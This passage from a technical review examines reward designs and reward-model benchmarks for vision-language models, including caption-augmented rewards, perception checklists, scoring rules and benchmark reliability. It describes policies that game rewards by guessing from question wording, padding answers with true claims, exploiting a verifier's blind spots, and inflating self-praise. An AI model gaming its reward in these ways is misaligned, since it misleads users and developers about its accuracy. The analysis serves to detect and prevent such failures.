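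Without a penalty, the model answered at least 78% of the questions correctly with the frames in random order. This doesn't prove that it was guessing, because shuffling leaves every frame intact. If the question is what a dog did after leaving the sofa, and the only other thing it does in the video is eat, a model can answer from the frames in any order.

The timing of the penalty also seemed to matter. Xu restarted training from checkpoints before, during and after the sharp rise, and applied a penalty of strength 1 for 50 steps. VHS ended at 0.60 in the run from the earliest checkpoint and at about 0.74–0.78 from the middle one. It stayed between 0.78 and 0.88 in the run from the latest checkpoint. Xu concludes that the penalty works best before the shortcut has formed.

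But in the run with the same penalty from the start, VHS still rose to about 0.89 before falling to 0.67. So an early penalty didn't always prevent the rise, though a policy could recover with more steps. A late penalty may also act slowly because of how GRPO learns. If every sampled answer to a question is correct and survives shuffling, all the answers score 0 at strength 1, and the group provides no learning signal. Each starting point had only one run, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

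Replacing the videos with blank ones would help test Xu's reading by showing how much of the unpenalised model's 82% accuracy comes from wording. If accuracy barely fell, Xu would be right about the guessing. If it fell sharply, the model must have been using the frames, though perhaps not their order. Testing the penalised models with a different change to the video, such as cutting out the event in question, would show whether they follow events or only react to shuffling.

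Questions known to depend on the order of the frames would be a better test still. Two videos could show the same events in opposite orders, as in the paired plots of Ye and colleagues, so that the same question has a different right answer for each. A policy that merely changes its answer would rarely get both right. On questions where order is irrelevant, a policy that understood the video would keep its answer after shuffling, while one trained to react to shuffling would tend to change it. Xu also notes that all the results come from one model and one kind of penalty, so the sharp rise at steps 16 to 24 needs to be replicated in other model families and sizes.

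## Rewards that check an answer against the picture

A reward based only on the final answer gives a model the same credit for a correct guess as for reading the picture. Several teams have therefore made part of the reward depend on whether the model read the picture correctly. To check this, the scorer needs some account of the picture, and the designs differ mainly in where that account comes from.

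### Captions for the reward model

LLaVA-RLHF was the first vision-language chat model trained with RLHF, and its developers ran into reward hacking in their first experiments. The 10,000 human comparisons in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) cost about $3,000. Annotators had to prefer the answer with fewer hallucinations and consider helpfulness only to break ties. The reward model started from the same supervised model as the policy, and it sometimes failed to detect what the policy invented.

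To fix this, they gave the reward model text about the picture as well as the picture. The text was five captions written by people for ordinary photos, and three explanations of the right answer for some knowledge questions. If none of the captions for the dog photo mentions a red ball, even a reward model that is bad at recognizing objects can give a lower score to an answer that mentions one.

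| Training of the 7B policy | Reward model | LLaVA-Bench (conversation) | MMHal-Bench (hallucination, out of 6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised only | – | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 7B | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 13B | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| RLHF with added facts | 13B | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Ordinary RLHF made the policy better at conversation but no more truthful by this measure, and Sun and colleagues suspect that it had learned to get higher scores from the reward model by giving longer answers. The added facts helped, but the same version also deducted reward for length and for wrong answers to questions with a known answer. MMHal-Bench is small, and the team warns that short or evasive answers can score well on it.

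Many details in an answer also can't be checked against a caption. The team gives an example of a more helpful answer about a photo with a sign that reads "Welcome to Houston, Texas". The reference answer infers an airport in Houston, while the trained model names George Bush Intercontinental Airport and cites the sign as evidence. Houston has two large airports, so the name looks like a guess, but a caption about travellers with luggage would not contradict it.

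Later developers adapted the idea. In the Qwen and StepFun recipes, for example, a model compares open-ended answers with a reference answer.

### A critique before the score

The reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on MM-RLHF writes its own account in the form of a critique $c$, and its score depends on the question, the answer and the critique. It learns the critiques by imitating the annotators' notes, which GPT-4o expanded because the originals were too terse. It learns the scores from the usual preference loss, with the reference critiques supplied:

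$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,c_w) - r(x,y_l,c_l)\big)$$

The team tested several versions on 170 pairs held out from the same dataset.

| Version | Pairs ranked correctly | Questions with every pair correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score only, no critique | 75% | 50% |
| Critiques learned from the original notes | 79% | 57% |
| Critiques learned from the expanded notes | 85% | 67% |
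| Annotators' own critiques supplied at test time | 93% | 87% |

The percentages in the last column imply about 46 questions, so the rise from 50% to 67% is eight questions. The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the annotators who wrote these critiques also ranked the answers. A note that an answer gets a colour wrong therefore largely reveals the label. The row does show that the score depends on the critique, so if the critique mentions a ball that isn't there, the score will probably be wrong too. Averaging over several sampled critiques lowered accuracy, because an occasional wrong critique distorted the average.

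*BaseReward* reports a less favourable comparison for reward models that write critiques. With the same 200,000 preference pairs and the same base model, a critique-writing model scored 62.8% on VL-RewardBench, against 75.6% for one that only outputs a number. GPT-4o wrote the training critiques this time, without human notes, and the paper attributes the lower score to their quality. Some of the gap may also come from the number-only model's scoring layers, since 75.6% matches the result for a tuned two-layer version, while a plain one-layer version scored 70.3%. The critique-writing model did much better on safety questions (78.5% against 42.9%), so writing a critique seems to help more with some judgements than others.

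### Separate scores for separate qualities

A single number also hides why an answer lost. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, built a reward model called VL-MDR that scores 21 qualities, such as object location, counting and privacy. From the image and question alone, it picks the three most relevant qualities and gives them weights $\alpha_k$ that add up to 1. It then reads the answer, gives each quality a raw score $s_k$, and combines them:

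$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k}\alpha_k\,\sigma(s_k)$$

Suppose it picks object location, object attributes and the general scene for the dog photo, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. "A green sofa" scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, for a total of 0.74. The answer with the invented ball scores 0.6 on location but 0.9 on the other two, so it wins with 0.75. A developer can at least see the low location score and change the weights, which a single overall score wouldn't allow.

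None of VL-MDR's 21 qualities is specifically about hallucination. They mostly describe what a question is about, and VL-MDR picks three of them before it processes the answer. An invented detail unrelated to the question may therefore fall outside all three, although the score for a related quality could still reflect it.

In an ablation with 200,000 pairs, VL-MDR scored 70.8% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 64.6% for a version with a single score. Most of this gain remained (68.7%) when the team kept the 21 scores but removed the labels showing which answer was better on each quality. The benefit for the trained policy is less clear. Chen and colleagues used several reward models to choose preference pairs for DPO training of LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The policy trained on pairs chosen with VL-MDR got the same score on MMHal-Bench (4.2) as the one trained on pairs chosen with Skywork-VL, a single-score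 reward model, and nearly the same score on a conversation test (77.9 compared with 77.6).

### A perception test before the reasoning counts

PEARL tests the policy on the picture separately. In *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) observed that ordinary GRPO training reduced a model's reasoning errors on a set of maths problems but hardly changed its perception errors. So for each training problem, they had GPT-4.1 write a checklist of simple questions about the picture, with short answers that a rule can check. A problem about a bar chart might come with questions about the heights of two bars.

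The policy answers the whole checklist five times, and its average score is $\bar R_p$. If $\bar R_p$ is zero, training skips the main problem. Otherwise the policy answers the main problem five times, and training multiplies the usual GRPO values by a factor that depends on the checklist:

$$\hat A_r \leftarrow \hat A_r \cdot \min(\bar R_p,\ 0.5)$$

The policy also earns a small reward for the checklist answers themselves.

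The gate is much looser than it sounds. With four questions and five attempts at each, one correct answer out of 20 opens it, though the factor is then only 0.05. Ten correct answers give the full factor of 0.5.

A more basic limit is that the factor is the same for all five answers to the main problem, so the checklist only changes how much the policy learns from that problem. If one answer comes from a careful reading of the chart and another is a guess that reaches the same result, GRPO reinforces both equally.

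Results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over six reasoning benchmarks, suggest that practice on the checklist matters more than the gate.

| Training | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| GRPO | 44.2 |
| GRPO with checklist reward | 45.8 |
| The same, with looser filtering of examples and no KL penalty | 46.7 |
| Full PEARL, with the gate and the factor | 47.9 |
| PEARL with no reward for the checklist answers | 44.8 |

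The gate and the factor added 1.2 points when the policy also earned reward for the checklist. Without that reward, the rest of the method was only 0.6 points better than GRPO. PEARL also outperformed GRPO on a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, raising its average from 62.0 to 63.5, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 61.1.

A policy can pass the checklist without using what it perceived. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) tests five models for this, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro. In one task, a model lists everything in the picture that a question could refer to. If there are several candidates, it should ask which one the user means or cover them all, and the test counts how often it answers about only one. According to the paper's subtitle, the models perceive evidence but fail to act on it.

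### A description that must replace the picture

*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has the policy describe the picture before it reasons and answers. The same model then tries to answer the question again using only the description, without the picture. If it succeeds, the policy earns a reward for the description, in addition to the usual reward for a correct answer. The method needs no second model, but it lengthened a training run from 10.5 hours to 13.

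For the dog photo, "a dog on a green sofa" passes this test, while "a dog in a living room" probably fails. "A dog on a green sofa, with a red ball beside its paws" also passes, even if the photo shows no ball, because the ball does not affect the answer. A description can also pass by stating the answer outright, and if the wording of the question reveals the answer, any description passes. The reward checks whether a description is sufficient to answer the question, so it catches only falsehoods that lead to a wrong answer.

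Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 52.2 on seven benchmarks when trained with the description reward and 50.7 when trained on the same data without it. MiMo-VL-7B, from another developer, gained more, from 46.0 to 49.5. But in the PEARL team's comparison on a different set of benchmarks, the 7B version of Vision-SR1 scored 42.1 and ordinary GRPO scored 44.2. That team was testing a competing method, and the Vision-SR1 and GRPO models were trained on different data.

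Li and colleagues also measured how often the policy answered correctly although its description was insufficient, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to read the descriptions. If the new reward reduces guessing, this rate should drop clearly. For the 7B model it dropped only from 10.1% to 9.8%, and on RealWorldQA, a test with photos taken from vehicles, it rose from 10.8% to 13.4%. The measure is flawed because Gemini can guess an answer from the question, so a useless description can count as sufficient. Even so, these results give little support to the idea that accuracy improved because the model guessed less.

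### Measured error as the reward

Some tasks need no judgement because software can measure how far an answer is from the truth. *PerPO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses two such measures: the overlap between the model's bounding box and an annotated one, and the number of edits needed to turn the model's transcript of a page into the real text.

The team sampled 20 answers per question, ranked them by this score, and trained the policy on all the pairs in the ranking. In the simplest setting, each pair's weight is proportional to the difference between its two scores. If three boxes overlap the true one by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the pair with the best and worst boxes gets half the total weight, and the other two pairs get a quarter each. In the team's comparison, ordinary DPO used only the best and worst answers.

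PerPO raised LLaVA-v1.5-7B's accuracy at locating objects on the RefCOCOg test from 49.3% to 59.6%, compared with 55.1% for DPO and 54.7% for supervised training. It also reduced a related model's transcription errors. Removing the image reduced the performance of PerPO's policy more than that of DPO's, which suggests that PerPO's policy depended more on the picture.

The gains carried over only partly to ordinary conversation. LLaVA-v1.5-7B's average score on MMHal-Bench improved, but the share of its answers containing a hallucination rose from 54% to 57%. The two other training methods did worse. The rise in hallucinations is not surprising, because the location questions always concern an object in the photo, so the policy never had to learn to say that an object is absent.

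### One false claim among four

All these designs combine several facts about an answer into one reward, and how they combine them changes what the policy learns. For example, the answer "The dog is asleep on a green sofa, with a red ball beside its paws" makes four claims: there is a dog, it is asleep, it is on a green sofa, and there is a ball. Only the last is false. The table compares three scoring rules, assuming a verifier that makes no mistakes. The first gives the share of claims that are true. The second gives 1 point per true claim and deducts 2 per false one. The third is a hard gate, which gives 1 if every claim is true and 0 otherwise.

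| Answer | True claims | False claims | Average | Penalty | Hard gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answer with the ball | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| The same, plus four obvious truths | 7 | 1 | 0.88 | 5 | 0 |
| The answer without the ball | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| "A green sofa" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging lets true claims dilute the false one, so adding that the dog has ears and the sofa has cushions raises the score without correcting anything. Padding is rewarded even more under the penalty rule, where the padded answer with the ball scores higher than the accurate answer without it. A verifier can be instructed to guard against this. For example, Yao and colleagues instructed a model judge to count a response as ungrounded if it merely lists detected objects.

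The penalty does have one useful property, which is that it sets a standard of confidence. If a claim is true with probability $p$, adding it raises the expected reward when

$$p - 2(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when } p > \tfrac23.$$

With a deduction of 9 instead of 2, the policy should add a claim only if the claim is more than 90% likely to be correct. A developer can choose the deduction to suit the application.

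Under the hard gate, adding true claims can't make up for a false one, but the policy also gains no reward by including anything it is not certain of. "A green sofa" gets the same reward as the fuller true answer, and so does "I can't tell", which makes no claims about the picture. The gate also penalizes long answers unfairly when the verifier makes mistakes. If the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently of each other, an answer with three true claims passes 86% of the time, but one with 20 true claims passes 36% of the time.

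### Saying less, and what the reference leaves out

A reward that checks only the claims an answer makes doesn't penalize omissions, so a policy can often raise its expected reward by dropping a doubtful claim. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a photo shows a parked motorcycle and the question asks for the rider's gender. The right answer is that nobody is riding it. LLaVA-RLHF replied that the image did not provide enough information, and added that the rider could be a man or a woman. This reply avoids a false statement about gender but doesn't correct the question's false premise. The mDPO results show a similar pattern, with the policy hallucinating less but also mentioning fewer of the objects in the picture.

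The obvious counterweight is to reward an answer for covering the facts that matter, which requires a list of them. That list is short for a geometry problem, but nobody can write a complete one for "Tell me about this photo". The scorer then treats a true detail that is missing from the list the same way as an invented one.

A longer checklist does not necessarily help. PEARL tested a denser one by having a model describe each picture in detail and then derive questions from the description. The average score fell from 47.9 to 45.5. PEARL concludes that relevance to the problem matters more than coverage. The longer checklists may also have contained more errors, because they were less closely tied to a question with a known answer than the original checklists were.

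### When the verifier makes the same mistakes

Suppose a policy mistakes a fold in a cushion for a ball in 100 photos. A verifier that makes this mistake in 10% of such photos, independently of the policy, would accept about 10 of the 100 false claims. A verifier built from the same model might accept 80. Training with the second verifier teaches the policy to drop the 20 rejected claims, but the other 80 remain undetected. In their survey, Wang and colleagues write that, in general, policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots.

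In LLaVA-RLHF, an early case, the developers attributed the reward model's weakness to the supervised model from which both it and the policy were trained. Human-written captions helped because people do not make the same mistakes. Vision-SR1 goes further by using the policy as its own verifier, but it still needs a known answer to judge whether the description was good enough. PerPO relies on annotations. PEARL takes its checklist answers from another model, GPT-4.1, so the policy loses reward for reading a bar in a chart correctly if GPT-4.1 misread it.

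Filtering the training data can also introduce shared errors. Chen and colleagues kept a preference pair for VL-MDR only if three vision-language models all agreed with its original label, which removed 22% of the pairs. Many of the removed labels were probably wrong, but the filter would also have discarded any pair where a person noticed a detail that all three models missed. Such pairs could have taught the reward model to do better than those three models.

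A reward can put extra weight on errors that human reviewers would miss. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 2,728 examples and separated hallucinations that people easily detect from those they struggle to detect. They trained three models with larger penalties for wrong answers to questions where people struggle to detect errors. Compared with training for accuracy alone, this raised accuracy on those questions by 5.8 to 9.7 percentage points. The method requires knowing which answers are wrong, so it cannot replace a reliable reference.

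### Weaker verifiers, several verifiers and tools

A verifier can be less capable than the policy, since checking one claim is often easier than writing a whole answer. The clearest evidence comes from agents in simulated environments. In *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), a verifier helps a policy choose between possible actions. Using the policy's own base model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, as the verifier without extra training did not improve success rates. But a small verifier trained for the task raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is more than 20 times its size, from 30% to 38%.

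This experiment used the verifier only to select actions. A verifier that helps with selection may still be too weak for training, because a policy trained against it could learn to exploit its mistakes, as happened with the small maths verifier described in *From Accuracy to Robustness*.

Results on reward benchmarks also suggest that training matters more than size. Prompted as a judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 36.9% across the three categories of VL-RewardBench, and the 72B version averaged 52.7%. VL-MDR, which Chen and colleagues built from the 7B model, averaged 71.8%. Some of this gain could come from learning which wording is usually preferred, since training on preference pairs also rewards that. Similarly, *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which is about checking whether an image fits a prompt, points out that a verifier rewarded only for its verdict can do well by guessing or following superficial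 patterns.

Even a perfect verifier cannot select a good answer if the policy never produces one. In the MM-RLHF experiments, Zhang and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from LLaVA-OneVision-7B and used reward models to choose pairs for DPO. On some difficult multiple-choice questions, all eight answers were wrong. Better reward models improved the results slightly, but human-ranked pairs with answers from stronger models worked far better.

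Combining verifiers helps to the extent that they fail on different claims. If two verifiers each miss 20% of false claims and an answer must satisfy both, 4% of false claims pass when the verifiers' errors are independent and 20% pass when the errors are identical. Requiring both also rejects more true claims. In MM-RLHF, sampling several critiques from one reward model gave no benefit, which would be expected if the critiques rely on the same visual perception.

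Checks that work in different ways are more promising. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025) has a model choose the checks for each training example. The model's instructions call for a visual grounding check in almost every case, exact matching for counts and multiple-choice questions, and a tolerance for small errors in continuous numbers. Exact matching can catch a wrong count that the grounding check accepts, because it uses a reference answer instead of the picture. Open-ended chat often has no reference answer, so only the checks that depend on a model's vision remain.

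None of these designs gives the verifier tools to zoom in or search the web. The nearest comparison is in LLaVA-RLHF, whose 13B reward model was larger than the 7B one and also received higher-resolution images. The 13B model improved the conversation score but left the hallucination score unchanged. A zoom tool could help more than higher resolution did, since a close crop recovers detail that the encoder loses, and a search would show that Houston has more than one airport. But the verifier has to decide when to use these tools. If it confidently mistakes the fold in the cushion for a ball, nothing prompts it to zoom in unless its instructions require a closer look at every claim.

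## What benchmarks of reward models measure

Before using a reward model or a judge in training, developers usually measure how often it agrees with the labels on a benchmark of preference pairs. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. For the photo of the dog, a reward model passes if it scores "A green sofa" above the answer with the invented red ball, whether the gap is 0.8 or 0.001.

### Four sets of pairs

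*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) is the oldest of the four main benchmarks. It had 1,250 pairs at publication, and later papers count 1,247. Existing preference datasets supplied 183 pairs on general questions and 749 on hallucinations. Many of these come from RLAIF-V and WildVision, and others come from VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V, the three datasets in which Li, Wen and colleagues found text-only shortcuts. The remaining 318 pairs use reasoning problems answered by GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o drafted the labels for these, and people checked every label in the benchmark.

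*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 pairs in six areas. Paid experts labelled the 2,421 pairs of long answers to general, academic and mathematical questions. For the academic and mathematical questions, the benchmark pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, chosen from ten sampled from a single model, so style reveals little about the label. The remaining pairs use ready-made labels. In 1,200 of them, the losing answer is a wrong option or number, so a judge that can answer the question can pick the winner without comparing the answers in any other way. A restrictive licence kept 500 pairs about hateful memes out of the release, so later studies use 4,711.

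MM-RLHF-RewardBench has only 170 pairs, held out from the human rankings in MM-RLHF. Its stricter measure, Acc+, counts a question as correct only if the reward model ranks every pair of answers to it correctly.

Multimodal RewardBench 2 has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks. Three of the tasks involve generating images, so only the fourth, visual reasoning, resembles chat. In each visual reasoning pair, the preferred answer is correct and three annotators found no major error in its reasoning. The other answer is either wrong or has major reasoning errors that all three noticed.

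| Benchmark | Pairs | Early top score | Later scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VL-RewardBench | 1,247 | 67.2%, Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2024 | 83.5%, DT2IT-MRM; 70.2%, GPT-5.2 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 5,211, later 4,711 | 72.0%, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, early 2025 | 79.3%, DT2IT-MRM; 75.3%, GPT-5.2 |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 170 | 82–85%, MM-RLHF's own reward model, 2025 | 91.8%, BaseReward; 89.4%, DT2IT-MRM; 68.2%, GPT-5.2 |
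| Multimodal RewardBench 2, reasoning | 1,000 | 79.5%, Gemini 3 Pro, January 2026 | – |

Zhang and colleagues built the reward model DT2IT-MRM from Qwen3-VL-8B and their cleaned preference data. All these scores date from April 2026 or earlier, so newer models may well do better.

DT2IT-MRM, a small trained reward model, beats GPT-5.2 on all three older benchmarks, but that advantage may not carry over to answers from newer systems. Zhang and colleagues report results for it only on those three benchmarks. On text-only answers in the reasoning task of Multimodal RewardBench 2, the trained reward model UnifiedReward scored 55.1%, compared with 53.7% for its base model without preference training and 83.8% for GPT-5. Hu and colleagues suspect that reward models trained on the output of older systems are less accurate on the output of newer ones.

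### What can move a score

In a tenth of the released pairs in Multimodal RewardBench (508 pairs), the correct response always says that the answer is unclear, so a model can get all of them right by always preferring that response. One such question is whether the person in a photo is rich or poor. GPT-4o got 74.8% of these pairs right, GPT-5.2 got 99.8%, and Llama-3.2-11B got 20.9%.

Zhang and colleagues list overall scores of 70.8% for GPT-4o and 75.3% for GPT-5.2, but GPT-4o's score is a plain average of seven category scores, while GPT-5.2's weights the categories by size. Weighted the same way, GPT-4o scores 72.8%. Without the 508 bias questions, GPT-4o scores 72.6% and GPT-5.2 scores 72.3%, so GPT-5.2, which is at least a year newer, was no better overall on the rest of the benchmark. It did better on maths and academic questions, but it matched human preferences less often (57.5%,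 against 69.0%) when both answers were equally correct and the label recorded only a preference.

The order of the answers can matter even more. R1-Reward, a judge that writes out its reasoning before choosing, was reported to score 71.9% on VL-RewardBench and 82.2% on Multimodal RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues found that the original evaluation always put the better answer first. In their test it scored 50.8% and 53.0%, although some of the drop came from outputs that got stuck in loops and gave no usable verdict. They also dispute BaseReward's reported 82.2% on VL-RewardBench, because its scores on the benchmark's three parts, weighted by size, average about 86%.

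High scores do not require training on pictures, either. *BaseReward* reports that a reward model trained only on a text preference dataset called Olmo-2 scored 71.4% on Multimodal RewardBench, about the same as the best judges of early 2025. It scored 80.0% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench and 59.8% on VL-RewardBench. It did receive the images during the test, and it started from a vision-language model, so this isn't evidence that anyone can pass these benchmarks blind. (The judges that Zou and colleagues tested on VL-RewardBench did lose only a few points without the images.)

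### How large a difference has to be

Even with perfect labels, a score depends on which pairs happened to end up in the benchmark. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent pairs, the usual 95% margin is

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A score of 80% on 170 pairs has a margin of error of 6.0 points either way. The margin is 2.5 points for a score of 70% on 1,247 pairs and 1.2 points for 72% on 5,211 pairs.

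The margin of error for MM-RLHF-RewardBench is wider than it would be for 170 independent pairs, because its 170 pairs come from about 46 questions. If a reward model misreads one photo, it may get every pair about that photo wrong. Acc+ has one result per question, so a score of 72% has a margin of about 13 points. On ordinary accuracy, BaseReward scores 91.8% and DT2IT-MRM scores 89.4%, a difference of four pairs.

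Testing two reward models on the same pairs makes the comparison a little more precise, because pairs on which they agree don't affect the gap between their scores. If they disagree on 15% of VL-RewardBench, or 187 pairs, the margin of error for that gap is about 2.1 points, still larger than many published improvements.

Averaging benchmark scores creates another problem, because the result depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. Uncleaned public data lowered the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' reward model over all the pairs but raised the plain average of its three benchmark scores from 81.0% to 81.7%. The data included MM-RLHF, and the model's score on the 170 test pairs related to MM-RLHF rose from 84.7% to 92.9%. A plain average gives those 170 pairs as much weight as another benchmark's 4,711.

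### What filtering does

Li, Wei and colleagues wanted pairs that would stay difficult for strong models. For the general and hallucination questions, they had four small open models judge each candidate pair three times, and kept only the 3,785 pairs that all four got wrong. Human checks reduced these to 932. Gemini models scored above 95% on pairs drawn at random with the same mix of tasks, but the filtering lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score to 67.2%.

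The filter also explains some scores far below chance. Qwen2-VL-7B got only 28.3% of the benchmark right, but it was one of the four models whose mistakes determined which pairs were kept. Taking the majority of several votes can lower such scores further. If a judge is right about a pair 40% of the time, the majority of five independent votes is right only 32% of the time. This may be why Qwen2-VL-72B did worse with five votes than with one.

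Li and colleagues conclude from the benchmark that judges struggle more with basic perception than with reasoning. GPT-4o mini, for example, was wrong on 67.9% of pairs about whether an object was present, while the average error rate on reasoning pairs was 41.8%. But only the perception pairs had gone through the filter, so their higher error rate may reflect how the team selected them as much as any weakness in perception.

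Multimodal RewardBench 2 uses a different filter for its three image-generation tasks. Nine judges compared each pair in both orders, and Hu and colleagues dropped the pair as easy if at least 90% of the 18 verdicts agreed. Because they did this before people labelled the pairs, the filter would also have removed pairs on which nearly all the judges made the same mistake. VL-RewardBench instead deliberately collects errors that its small models share. A developer who worries that a policy and its judge share blind spots can learn more from this approach, at least while the small models still resemble the ones in use.

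Annotators then rated about 5,900 of the remaining pairs, with three people per pair. The team removed pairs if the ratings were far apart, the average was close to the middle of the scale, or the majority called a tie. About half the pairs remained, and annotators agreed with one another on these 95.6% of the time. The claim that people exceed 90% while Gemini 3 Pro reaches 74% to 80% comes from this result.

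The human figure therefore applies only to clear cases. If people had agreed 60% of the time on the discarded half, their agreement over all the pairs would have been about 78%. A judge would also do worse on these harder pairs, so including them would not necessarily close the gap. The reasoning task has no comparable human figure, because the team relied partly on unanimous agreement among annotators to build those pairs.

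Pairs also differ in whether both answers came from the same model. On the image-generation tasks, the best judges' agreement with people was 5 to 13 percentage points higher when the answers came from different models. This matters for training because GRPO compares answers from the same policy. On the reasoning task, the difference was small and inconsistent. Gemini 3 Pro scored 78.7% on pairs from one model and 79.8% on the others, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on pairs from one model. Whether an answer contained images mattered far more on this task, as expected given the judges' bias towards answers with images.

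### Picking the best of several answers

A benchmark is useful to a developer if reward models that score higher on it also work better in practice. The easiest way to check is best-of-N selection, which needs no training. Li and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question in MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level problems, and had six judges choose among them. Judges with higher accuracy on VL-RewardBench tended to choose better answers. The correlation was 0.946 when Qwen2-VL-7B wrote the answers and 0.914 when LLaVA-OneVision-7B did. When GPT-4o was the judge, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%.

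The correlation of 0.914 is based on only six judges, and by the standard formula its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.99. MMMU-Pro is also one of the sources of VL-RewardBench, so the two tests overlap in subject. A judge as strong as GPT-4o can often solve the problem itself and pick the answer that matches, so the correlation may partly reflect general ability, which would raise both scores.

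Hu and colleagues repeated the exercise with seven judges on four tasks and found correlations above 0.8 every time. On EMMA, a test of visual reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32% to 45% when GPT-5 chose among eight of its answers.

The link between benchmark scores and downstream performance may weaken on tasks unlike those in the benchmark. *Omni-RewardBench* (Chan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) evaluated more than 20 models as judges of material that combines text, audio and images. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.94 with downstream performance on tasks similar to the benchmark's and 0.72 on others.

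### From a benchmark to a trained policy

The most thorough test of how benchmark scores relate to training uses text-only models. Most items in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) have one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing on them is right 25% of the time. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with results when each model chose the best of 16 answers.

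Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the policy Tulu 3 8B with PPO. The policy's average score on nine tests was 54.1 before this training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised it to about 60, provided that they shared the policy's model lineage and had trained on similar prompts. Very low benchmark scores were somewhat predictive of poor results, but above that level a higher score made almost no difference. Reward models from a different lineage did much worse, including some with the highest benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks, and they advise developers to apply the recipe of a top reward model to their own base model.

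An earlier text-only study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to go with worse results after training.

Accuracy does not measure the size of the gap between scores. Suppose one reward model scores "A green sofa" 2.0 and the answer with the ball 1.2, while another scores them 1.22 and 1.20. Both pass the benchmark item. With $\beta = 0.1$ in the RLHF formula, the first shifts the odds towards the short answer by a factor of about 3,000 and the second by a factor of 1.2. GRPO's rescaling removes much of this difference, but it can also magnify small errors. RewardBench 2 includes a small related test, using questions that have several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and if the gap between right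 and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right answers.

There seems to be no multimodal version of the experiment with 17 reward models. The nearest evidence comes from comparisons of two or three. *BaseReward* also compares its own reward model with R1-Reward in the GRPO experiment with Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The policy trained with BaseReward scored higher on seven of nine measures, by 0.5 to 2.6 points, although the paper states that it won on all of them. Training with R1-Reward raised the policy's win rate on WildVision, a conversation test, from 48.4% to 51.4%, even though Zhang and colleagues found that R1-Reward performed close to chance on two benchmarks. During training, R1-Reward compared every pair of answers in both orders, so a preference for the first answer would largely cancel out.

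Zhang and colleagues used three reward models with LLaVA-OneVision-7B, first to choose the best of four answers and then to choose preference pairs for DPO. The last two columns show scores on LLaVA-Wilder, a test of open-ended conversation.

| Reward model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Best of four | After DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 63.4 | 60.9 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 65.8 | 66.6 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
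| Skywork-VL | 73.1 | 74.4 | 73.1 | 63.1 |
| DT2IT-MRM | 83.5 | 79.3 | 75.0 | 73.3 |

The reward model that scored best on the two benchmarks also gave the best results in both selection and training. But Skywork-VL, which beats IXC-2.5-Reward on both benchmarks and is far better at selection, was slightly worse for training. The same reversal appeared on a second conversation test. With only three reward models and no repeated runs reported, this could be chance, but it matches what Malik and colleagues found in text, where benchmark accuracy predicts selection results better than training results.

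Selection can fail too. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a stronger model, choosing responses with IXC-2.5-Reward or Skywork-VL lowered the MM-Vet score, and choosing them with DT2IT-MRM raised it by only 0.9 points.

### Answers that no benchmark contains

Best-of-N selection stays close to the policy's ordinary answers. With eight samples, the KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 1.2. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further, to answers that were extremely rare when the benchmark was built.

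Suppose one answer in 1,000 praises its own accuracy, as the overtrained policy did when it described Diamond Head, and the reward model scores such praise 1.0 too high. A benchmark of 1,247 pairs contains 2,494 answers, so two or three would include the praise. Even if the reward model got all of those pairs wrong, its accuracy would fall by about 0.2 percentage points, well within the sampling error.

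The reward model's error on self-praise is too rare to affect its benchmark score. But if we train a policy against this reward model with $\beta = 0.1$, and the answers are otherwise equally good, the odds of self-praise rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and its share of answers goes from 0.1% to 96%.

A larger benchmark of the same kind would only estimate the 0.1% more precisely. To expose the error, someone would have to collect and label pairs of answers from a policy trained against this particular reward model. Those pairs would be out of date for the next reward model, whose errors may occur on different answers.

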